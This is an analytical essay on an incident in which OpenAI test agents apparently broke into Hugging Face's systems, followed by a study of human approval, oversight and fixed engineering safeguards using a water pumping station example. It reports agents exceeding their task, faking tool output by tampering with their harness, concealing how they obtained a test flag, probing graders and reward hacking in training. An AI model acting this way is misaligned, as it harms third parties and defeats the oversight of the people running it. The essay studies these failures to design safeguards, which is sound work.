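Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes anything important that was withheld. They couldn't run the internal model. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them.

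The basic facts don't depend on that analysis, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each traced the break-in from their own records. The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI mainly describes the agents as searching for the test answers, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly looking for information about the grader. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most of the agents therefore fit both explanations, and nobody carefully checked the classification.

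The agents also learned to falsify their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain fake tool output, because the agent had tampered with the software that executed its tool calls. All the cases found were small trials. OpenAI says no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fake output in the investigators' transcripts, unless the transcripts came from different logs.

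If the agent can run commands on the computer that hosts the harness, it may be able to alter the harness's record. When the engineer at the pumping station compares that record with the PLC's, the PLC's record is useful as a second source only if the agent can't alter it too.

OpenAI's agents weren't the only ones to misbehave in tests. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and they cite an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. A rate can't be calculated from these incidents without the total number of runs.

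### Newport's case against the loop

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the loop. The model only suggests actions, and a program called the harness carries them out. A single suggestion can be excellent, especially about computer code, but Newport compares automatically executing thousands in a row to the game of telephone, in which a message becomes more garbled with each player. If the harness also has powerful tools and nobody supervises it, he expects unpredictable behaviour and real damage.

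Newport objects to calling this behaviour plotting. The agents' written reasoning is model output, and studies have found that such text sometimes gives a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Models are also trained on many stories about AI escaping human control. He cites research in which mentioning in a prompt that the model is an AI made its output more like those stories. He therefore thinks the alarming quotations from July were probably rationalisations based on familiar fiction.

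Newport points out that most AI systems that match or exceed people at some task are predictable and raise no such concerns. For cybersecurity, he would have an expert converse with a model trained on hacking and decide what to do with its suggestions. He sees no reason to run the loop instead, except for the publicity from a high benchmark score. This claim is the weakest part of his case, because OpenAI says it uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and a conversation with an expert wouldn't reveal what an agent can do alone.

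He recommends that companies stop these experiments. He wants regulators to put strong constraints on systems that prompt a model in a loop, and to enforce them with "stringent liability standards" for any illegal or damaging activity. He also says commentators should drop the science fiction and ask companies why they run such tests.

On 1 September, Newport corrected part of his post, which had described a swarm of agents as a main loop that uses sub-agents to keep its prompts short. After reading more of METR's report, he added that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops on the same servers, presumably to save time. He also noted other commentators' point that the model was reportedly tuned towards cooperation, which might have made the messages between loops somewhat expected. His main argument still holds, but the model's training is now part of the explanation.

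### Did the agents drift?

Several readers replying to Newport's post reject the comparison with a garbled message. They argue that if errors had simply accumulated, separate agents should have behaved differently from one another. Instead, hundreds worked for days on the same two problems, making a flag look legitimately obtained and hiding that they had seen it earlier. They divided up the work, tested one another's methods and dropped those that failed. These actions are in the records, so the readers' argument doesn't depend on whether the agents' written reasoning was sincere.

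One reader, treating the agents as if they had aims, predicts that they would have submitted the flag and stopped if nothing had suggested that a grader would check how they got it. OpenAI could test this cheaply in a sealed environment by telling half of the agents that only the flag counts. If only the other half attacked, accumulated error would be a poor explanation for the attacks.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before Newport's post, argues that an AI that does only what it was told, but by means nobody intended, is exactly what safety researchers have long warned about. It acknowledges that a hacking test invites hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. It also describes a case at Anthropic involving a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. When the model came across the answers to a test, the tool's output was about covering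 the model's tracks. This evidence comes from the model's internal activity rather than its written reasoning, but it relies on the translation being accurate.

Newport's comparison is still partly right. Each agent had instructions to use one particular vulnerability, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a person. Each step followed sensibly from the one before, yet the result was far from what OpenAI had asked for, so an operator can't rely on an agent just because its actions make sense together.

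### What training contributed

OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and found that training had also rewarded some of the behaviour seen in July. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a post a certain time stamp but had no tool to do it, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

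This is the best evidence that the model mattered as well as the loop. It comes from OpenAI alone, because METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The internal model's 95% share of the attackers doesn't prove that it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI started on each model. If 95% of all the agents ran on the internal model, agents on either model were equally likely to join the attack.

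Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an open model from 2025 could break out of a sandbox and attack most networks in this way if somebody built a suitable harness for it. If he is right, the attack didn't require special training, and OpenAI's main mistake was a weak sandbox. But he doesn't report a test of this claim.

Even if training caused the behaviour, the company is still responsible, because it chose the rewards, the tools and the running time. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues, AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour without fully controlling them.

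### Would a person in the loop defeat the purpose?

In another reply to Newport, a reader argues that long-running agents can do work that a supervised model can't, because no person could approve every step. Reviewing 17,000 of the events that Hugging Face recorded, at ten seconds each, would take 47 hours without a break. The reader concludes that developers should run such agents responsibly instead of abandoning them.

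This is a good argument for keeping agents in software development, where they produce a lot of work that tests can check, but it doesn't show that they are safe. It is weaker for a water utility, where conventional software could control the pump while a person reviewed the agent's response to each unusual notice.

### Where the two sides differ in practice

Newport and his critics would agree on much of what an operator should do. OpenAI plans stricter isolation from the internet, several independent barriers and tools for quickly stopping a whole class of tests, all of which would make sense if Newport were right about the loop.

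The evidence also supports limits on running time. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Ending each run once the agent stopped making progress would probably have removed most of the reason for the attack.

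After a burst main, the pumping station's agent can't raise the water level as instructed. A very persistent model might look for another way to do it, such as using the engineer's saved password to operate the valve. The harness should stop the run and call an operator after several failed attempts.

OpenAI and Newport disagree about what to do after a company has set such limits. OpenAI intends to train its models to report broken tasks, stop safely, distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and stay within their permissions during long runs. If that worked well enough, a company could leave a loop unattended for some kinds of work. Newport would have companies stop running such loops and build more predictable systems.

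In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products. This is evidence that unattended loops are not all equally dangerous. But OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, and it had stopped all use of the internal model by 25 July.

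The risk can also remain substantial when a company runs many agents, even if each becomes a hundred times less likely to start an attack. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack, an attack is practically certain. At one in 100,000, the probability is still about 18%. One agent may be enough, because others can copy what it finds. In July, a single agent found the working credentials and the first way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds then joined in. Running fewer agents and keeping them properly apart would lower the risk even if the model stayed the same.

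### Who should pay for the damage?

Newport's phrase "stringent liability standards" could mean strict liability, though he doesn't specify this. Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution. To claim damages under the more common rule of negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and the decision on 27 June to let the run continue would be important evidence.

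Under strict liability, a court wouldn't have to decide whether the model or the loop was at fault. A company that trusted its training could keep running unattended agents but would have to pay for any harm they caused. That should encourage shorter runs and narrower permissions, if victims can find out who is responsible. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only when OpenAI contacted it.

Newport also says that OpenAI's system committed a felony. That claim is harder to support, because criminal law usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

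Liability has two further problems for infrastructure. Newport addresses the companies that build the models, but at the pumping station the utility might have written the harness, chosen the permissions and left the agent running, so a law would have to say how the utility and its supplier share the cost. Compensation paid afterwards also doesn't help a town while it has no water. Astral Codex Ten describes two proposals in the US Congress that would act earlier. One would require developers to publish their safety arguments, report critical incidents and undergo audits, and the other would require them to be able to switch their systems off quickly.

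### What evidence would settle it?

Researchers would have to change the model and the harness one at a time to separate their effects. They could build a sealed copy of the July test, with impossible tasks and imitation outside companies to attack, and run all four combinations of model and harness.

| | Lightweight harness, as in July | Commercial harness and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model as trained in July | About 700 agents joined the attack | More than a hundredfold reduction in preliminary tests, model not named |
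| Model retrained to stop when stuck | No result in OpenAI's August reports | No result in OpenAI's August reports |

If retrained models attacked as often as before in the lightweight harness, that would support Newport's view. If they rarely did so, even in runs of several days with many other agents, his critics would have good evidence that training can help. If only the commercial harness made a difference, operators would have to treat it as essential safety equipment and retest it after every change.

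The researchers would have to use temptations that hadn't appeared in training, because a model that has learned not to attack Hugging Face might still use a password it finds in a maintenance script. They would also have to make the test hard to recognise. The July agents spent days working out how a grader would see their transcripts, so a model rewarded for stopping properly might learn to do so only where a grader seems likely to look.

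To check OpenAI's explanation directly, outsiders would need far more access than they had in August. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then compare versions of a model from before and after the probing increased.

Even a good result would apply only to the tasks and running times in the test. A failure rate that is acceptable in a programming job may be far too high for controlling a pump. A utility would therefore need results from its own harness and equipment, including results from days when the agent's task is impossible.

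## Can a person who approves each action still catch the errors?

A person who reviews one request a minute will probably miss many of the unsafe ones. Suppose the utility requires an operator to approve each of its agent's actions, including a decision to leave the pump alone. At one request a minute, the operator reviews 480 in an eight-hour shift. If each review takes 30 seconds, they take four hours in total, and the gaps between requests are too short for much other work.

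If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, as assumed earlier, the operator sees an unsafe request in about one shift out of 21. If she approved every request without reading it, she would be right 99.99% of the time, and for weeks nobody could distinguish her decisions from a careful colleague's.

Careful reviewers get little encouragement, because nearly all of their rejections can turn out to be mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is unsafe, and an operator rejects every unsafe request but also 1% of the safe ones. She will reject about 100 safe requests for each unsafe one.

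The number of unsafe actions that get past the reviewer in a year is

$$m = N\,p\,(1 - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $p$ the share that are unsafe and $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches. Of the station's 53 or so unsafe requests a year, a reviewer who catches nine in ten lets about 5 through, and one who catches one in ten lets about 47 through.

### Watching for rare faults

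The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both tasks are difficult for someone who no longer runs the plant.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. At the pumping station, an operator reaches that point after about 30 of the shift's 480 requests. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator can likewise click "approve" without noticing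 what the request says.

She also sees a contradiction in the monitor's job. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The contradiction applies only partly to the pumping station, where anyone can see that 5 litres per second is wrong when the town draws 60. But if the model chose a number after reading a maintenance notice, a phone message and an hour of records, the operator would have to read them too to check it, and in 30 seconds the operator can judge only whether the number looks plausible.

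Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion instead of checking it. It is hard to break when the system is nearly always right, because accepting the suggestion usually works. Other demands on the operator's attention make it worse. CISA warns that false alarms from AI systems distract operators and can lead them to make further errors.

Bainbridge points out that automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a leak in the main grows by one litre per second each day. The agent raises the pump's flow to match, the tank stays at its usual level, and every request the operator approves looks reasonable. After 30 days, the pump has to deliver 30 litres per second more than the town uses. When morning demand reaches 85 litres per second, the pump can no longer keep up.

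### Taking over from the agent

An operator who only approves requests also loses practice at running the pump. Bainbridge reports studies of process operators moving a plant to a new level of output. Experienced operators got there smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot and undershot the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and she is most likely to have to take over after something has gone wrong.

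She also needs time to understand the current situation. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the earlier fire hydrant example, the tank reaches its lower limit in about 21 minutes.

Cockpit studies show that automatic help isn't always worth the extra checking. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. In another study by Ephrath, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Bainbridge gives no sample sizes for these studies, and the equipment was very different from a language model. Still, the results suggest that an agent would help least with routine pumping and most when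 a main bursts at night and several urgent messages arrive.

Bainbridge recommends that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she also recommends teaching general strategies. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other instruments or their own senses. At the station, an operator could measure the water in the tank. All this costs money, and Bainbridge expects the most reliable systems to need the most training because their operators get little practice.

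### How people review agents' work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding tool accepted 93% of its approval requests, and it describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe, and even a perfect reviewer at the pumping station would approve 99.99% of requests.

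Users also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises an Anthropic study, reports that automatic approval rises from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links these interruptions to moments when something seems unusual. Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each action to supervising, but these figures don't show whether they interrupt in time.

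Trust may not be the only reason people watch agents less closely. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched agents depended on risk, task difficulty, trust and time pressure. Several didn't always read the reasoning the agent displayed, because it took too long or there was too much of it.

Four experiments published in 2026 measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. A research vendor working for Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people Python tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks didn't reveal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked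 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web agent's finished answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request.

| Who measured | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
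| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in code | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer, when half were wrong | 54% (26 of 48, calculated from their averages) |
| Yan | An action beyond the user's request | 59.6% when people approved every action |

These rates don't show which method of review is best, because the tasks and the people differed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The pumping station would reach 50 prompts in the first hour.

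The testers also knew that the code wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an operator would. Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if those reviewers are much more careful than the testers were.

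Reviewers often don't know they have missed something. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the fault. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones either. Skill at the task was more informative. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A utility would probably want a reviewer who can run the pump, but constant reviewing allows that skill to fade.

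A visible failure may improve attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the obvious failure made no overall difference to later results. If the effect is real, a near miss wouldn't keep an operator alert for the next few hours.

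A clearer display can make reviewers faster without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an ordinary log of an agent's steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified wrong answers more quickly with the new display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. With the new display, they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In all three of the group's studies, participants relied on the agent's overall process, and some defended wrong answers because that process seemed reasonable.

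They took nearly four minutes per answer on average. At that pace, reviewing 480 requests would take about 30 hours. Judging a single set-point should be quicker than checking a finished web task, but 30 seconds may not be enough when the agent has based its request on several messages.

### Is human oversight enough?

The AI Now Institute says approval by a person isn't a reliable safeguard, because of automation bias and "prompt fatigue" among hurried reviewers. The institute's experiment tested prompt injection, not reviewers, but results from Anthropic and from Dissanayake and colleagues support its claim about frequent approvals.

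*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code is in that file.

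Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are bad approval steps, and that people do better when approvals are few, consequential and well informed. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of single permission requests. This difference doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans, because a user may reject a plan after changing her mind. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

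Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough to make people catch errors. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each rule, they chose whether to allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since what counted as excessive was debatable. For example, 30 of the 34 people who were asked about every action allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight.

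The quality of the information shown with each request probably matters more than the number of requests. In the clamped main example, the agent might submit a request to raise the flow to 95 litres per second. If the screen shows only "set flow to 95", a tired operator will probably accept. The screen could also show that the pump is at 65, the town is drawing 90, the crew's limit is 70, and the tank will fall from 3 metres to 2.5 in about 33 minutes if she refuses. She would then know what is wrong with the request and how long she has to phone the crew.

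The harness should take these facts from the instruments and the work order, not from the model's summary. In an early test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

The institute's conclusion is therefore well supported for approvals that arrive every minute. The defenders' reply is plausible for a few decisions per shift, but none of these experiments tested it on operators in a control room. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks. CISA still advises limiting how much AI actively controls plant equipment without a person in the loop, and a utility can follow that advice without assuming the person will catch every error.

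### Four ways to oversee an agent

A person can also oversee an agent without approving each action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position in the loop gives a person different information, delay and workload. The table applies this to the pumping station.

| Form of oversight | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
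| Approve each action | Part of every minute | Current readings, limits in force, predicted effect | Reject or change the set-point | Slow trends, rare errors late in a shift |
| Approve a plan | Perhaps ten minutes per plan | Expected demand, planned work, the agent's assumptions | Edit or refuse the plan | A wrong number in a single step |
| Supervise with a stop button | Constant attention or a reliable alarm | Live readings that the agent can't alter | Stop the agent and take over the pump | Damage that happens within seconds |
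| Review afterwards | Perhaps half an hour a day | Complete records from the harness and the PLC | Undo changes, reduce the agent's authority | Nothing in principle, but too late to prevent harm |

An operator who spends four hours on 480 short reviews could instead study 24 plans for ten minutes each. At 06:00, for example, the agent could propose a flow of 40 to 80 litres per second until noon and a lower range while a main is closed. Once the operator accepts the plan, the harness carries out set-points within the range and asks her about any others. She can't catch a wrong number she never sees, so a fixed check has to reject a set-point of 5.

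A stop button works only if there is time to use it. A mistaken set-point of 5 leaves about 45 minutes, but a pressure wave leaves only seconds. Bainbridge argues that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Ending the loop would leave the pump running at its last set-point, so the button must also withdraw the agent's credentials and return the pump to a flow that engineers have chosen in advance. The operator needs clear permission to press the button without first proving that something is wrong. OpenAI's staff let their test run continue after the alert in June.

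Reviewing actions afterwards helps people find problems that no single request reveals. A graph of the past month would show the growing leak, and a comparison with the work orders would show that the agent was no longer applying the crew's limit. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and also need to supervise the agents during the work.

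*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to each action's impact. The station could record routine set-points for staff to review the next day, but require an operator's approval to open the valve to the neighbouring town. An operator who gets that request twice a month has time to phone the town before answering.

To measure how many errors its reviewers catch, the utility could occasionally plant an unsafe request that the harness will never execute. If the reviewers caught 27 of 30, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 73% and 98%. The utility would have to do this sparingly, because even one planted request per shift would make unsafe requests about 22 times as common, and Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system when somebody artificially increases its failures.

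## Which safeguards work without trusting the model?

A safeguard works without trusting the model if it runs outside the model and the model can't change it. Its effect is the same whether the model made an ordinary mistake, followed instructions in a stranger's message or acted on an explanation it made up. No safeguard of this kind prevents every failure.

### Access and permissions

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent no write access: no tool for changing the flow, no credentials for the PLC and no network route to it. Removing the network route matters because agents sometimes find credentials that nobody meant them to have, as happened at PocketOS. A link that physically carries data only from the plant to the agent would make such credentials useless on that connection. A wrong recommendation can still reach the pump if an operator accepts it.

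If the agent has to act, the utility can limit what it may do. Its credentials could allow it to change only the flow set-point, and could expire after a few minutes so that a copy left in a log would soon stop working. But changing the set-point to 5 litres per second requires the same permission as changing it to 55, so narrow permissions can't stop the agent from sending a wrong value through a permitted tool.

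The utility can restrict approvals in the same way. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for a power grid's control room in which each approval works once, expires after five minutes by default, and is valid for only one user, session, tool and set of arguments. With this design, if an operator approved opening the neighbouring town's valve slightly, an agent at the station couldn't reuse that approval to open it fully.

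### Fixed limits on values and rates of change

A maximum of 110 litres per second is easy to enforce because the pump can't deliver more. A useful minimum is harder to choose. A flow of 5 litres per second is reasonable for a few hours at night, when the town draws 10, but dangerous in the morning, when it draws 60. A fixed minimum low enough for the night therefore also allows 5 litres per second in the morning.

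Limiting how fast the flow can change helps at any hour. Suppose the PLC allows a change of at most 10 litres per second each minute. If the model returns 5 instead of 55, the pump slows only to 45. If the town is drawing 60, the tank loses 0.9 centimetres instead of 3.3 before the next run can correct the mistake. The limit also keeps the agent from stopping the pump abruptly. But if the model repeats the error, the flow reaches 5 after five minutes.

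The limit slows correct responses too. When firefighters open hydrants and draw an extra 40 litres per second, the pump needs several minutes to catch up, and the tank's level drops about 3.6 centimetres more than it would without the limit. That drop is small, but a town without a tank might not be able to tolerate the delay.

These limits belong in the PLC, where an agent that gained control of the harness couldn't remove them. Temporary limits belong there too. If the operator had entered the clamped main's limit of 70 litres per second in the PLC, it would have stayed in force after her message dropped out of the prompt, though somebody would have had to remove it after the repair.

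### Caps on steps and running time

A cap ends a run that has gone on too long. At the station, the harness has to count across runs, because the outer loop starts a new run every minute. The PLC should also count pump starts and reject a seventh within an hour, whichever program requests it. A cap can't stop a harmful first action, and a very low cap can cut off useful work.

Mylonas and colleagues tested several of these controls. They placed a layer of ordinary code between a language model and nine tools for analysing a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission grid supplied with recorded measurements. The layer allows only listed tools and at most five steps per request, requires approval for certain actions, and copies numbers into each answer directly from the tools' results. The 118 test tasks included attacks such as false claims of authority and attempts to reuse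 an old approval.

The layer enforced all its rules in 1,416 runs with four models. Without it, one of those models carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval, and the tools' results fully supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. Mylonas and colleagues also switched off one control at a time.

| Control switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| Check on the form of each request | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
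| List of permitted tools | All 9 requests for other tools passed the layer, then failed because no such tool existed |
| Approval | The action ran without approval in all 45 cases |
| Cap of five steps | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and the longest made 14 calls |

The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. The model completed 19 of 24 longer tasks with a cap of three steps, and 21 of 24 with a cap of five or eight.

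Following the rules didn't guarantee correct work. In a separate set of 590 runs in which the layer again enforced every rule, the model completed about 94% of its tasks. It sometimes fetched the wrong data, such as a forecast of electricity generation instead of demand. In three cases it asked for approval to simulate the loss of one power line when the operator had requested a simulation of losing two.

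The experiment is good evidence that ordinary code can enforce permissions on a model. But it doesn't show that the permitted actions would be safe on a live grid, because the actions that needed approval were simulations and forecasts, and the test program took the operator's role.

### A watchdog and a fallback

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fixed response unless another program keeps resetting it. At the station, the harness could send the PLC a signal every minute. After three minutes without one, the PLC would stop accepting the agent's commands and control the pump with a simple rule based on the tank level. A lost connection would then not leave the pump at its last set-point into the night.

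The harness should send the signal to the watchdog only after the model has completed a run on fresh readings. If the harness sends it automatically, the watchdog will detect a crashed computer but not a model that has stopped answering.

An agent that sends wrong set-points on time will keep resetting the watchdog, so the PLC also needs to take over when the level leaves the permitted range of 2.5 to 4.5 metres. This would limit the damage from a long series of bad decisions, provided the level reading is correct.

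A fallback also covers cases where the harness keeps rejecting the model's proposals. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) restricts an agent with a finite-state machine, a list of a plant's possible states and the permitted moves between them. At the station, the list might allow the pump to go from "stopped" to "slow" but not straight to "full speed". If a proposed sequence contains a forbidden move, the program sends the model an explanation of the error and prompts it again. After a set number of failures, the design hands control to a cautious fixed policy or to a person.

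The tests of this planning used randomly generated lists of 4 to 25 states. Depending on the size of the list, GPT-4o found a valid sequence at the first attempt in 80 to 100% of cases, and always within five retries. On the largest lists, a small Llama model succeeded in only 25% of cases at first and 30% after the retries. It often failed because it repeated a sequence that the program had already rejected. These lists didn't represent a real plant, and a conventional search program would have found the shortest valid sequence every time.

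In a second experiment, models controlled two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The baseline was a PID controller, the standard method for holding a measurement at its set-point. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for the PID controller. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. The model took an average of 34 seconds to choose a new setting for the real heaters, and once took 73. All of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

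More important for safety, neither experiment used the fallback that the design describes. When the retries ran out, the planning program kept the last sequence, and the heater program applied the best setting available. Vyas and Mercangöz also define the checking agents through prompts, so the checks may depend on a language model too. Retrying can improve a proposal, but a program must discard rejected proposals to keep them from being carried out. At the station, the harness should discard them and leave the pump to the PLC's simple rule.

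### A separate safety instrumented system

The station's float switch does the job of a safety instrumented system. It is separate from the agent, the harness and the PLC, so it works whatever they do. According to Infocom, a Greek trade publication, some local controls blocked agents' commands in laboratory tests that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published in October 2026.

The switch protects only against overflow, and it can burst a main by stopping the pump at high flow. Replacing it with a networked sensor would remove much of the protection if anyone with access to the SCADA server could change the trip level.

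### Simulating each action before it runs

A runtime gate calculates the effect of a proposed action and refuses it if the result would break a rule. For the tank, the calculation could be

$$h_{\text{later}} = h + \frac{(q_{\text{set}} - q_{\text{town}})\,T}{A}$$

where $h$ is the current level, $q_{\text{set}}$ the proposed pump flow, $q_{\text{town}}$ the town's demand, $T$ the time ahead and $A$ the tank's floor area. Suppose the gate looks 30 minutes ahead and refuses any set-point that would take the level outside 2.5 to 4.5 metres. With the tank at 3 metres and the town drawing 60 litres per second, a set-point of 55 leads to 2.91 metres and passes. A set-point of 5 leads to 2.01 metres and fails. At night, when the town draws 10, a set-point of 5 passes. The gate can therefore make a distinction that no fixed minimum can.

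It doesn't detect dangers missing from its calculation. A set-point of 95 would keep the tank full and still break the clamped main.

The gate can also block the best available action. When a burst main drains 140 litres per second from the tank, the level falls from 3 metres to 2.46 in half an hour even at full pump speed, so the gate blocks that setting. If the pump then stays at 65, the level falls to 1.65 metres. A gate for this station would have to compare the effect of each action with the effect of blocking it, and call an operator when every option breaks a rule.

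*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, 5 generators and 20 lines. The possible actions were changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line, cutting customers' supply or doing nothing. Instead of a language model, the experiment used a random program that imitated an agent under attack and picked an unsafe action with 84% probability, so that figure doesn't measure how often a real model would be misled.

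The program produced 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials under simulated attack. Without a safeguard, all 421 went through. Checking the format of each command stopped none of them, because all were properly formatted. A filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and the gate let none through.

That last result shows that the gate's code worked as intended, but it is weak evidence about a real grid, because the experiment used the same grid model to run the gate and to judge which actions were unsafe. Rafy therefore gave the gate wrong information. When the actual loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When each line's actual capacity was 20% below the figure the gate used, it accepted 30%. With only a 5% error in line capacity, it still accepted 10%. The equivalent at the pumping station would be a gate that still used the main's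 normal capacity after a crew had put a clamp on the main.

### A forecast as the gate

Engineers may not have a reliable model of a plant. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, used a forecasting network, TimesFM, instead. They altered recorded tank levels from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant, to imitate attacks. When TimesFM predicted a level above 1,000 millimetres, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank. The program lowered the forecast by the amount of water each would remove and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak. It rejected any proposal that looked worse than doing nothing.

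The simple gate at the pumping station made no such comparison with doing nothing. Gopali and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, and that the program never executed such a proposal.

They ran 15 trials and repeated them with two older kinds of forecasting network, LSTM and TCN, in place of TimesFM.

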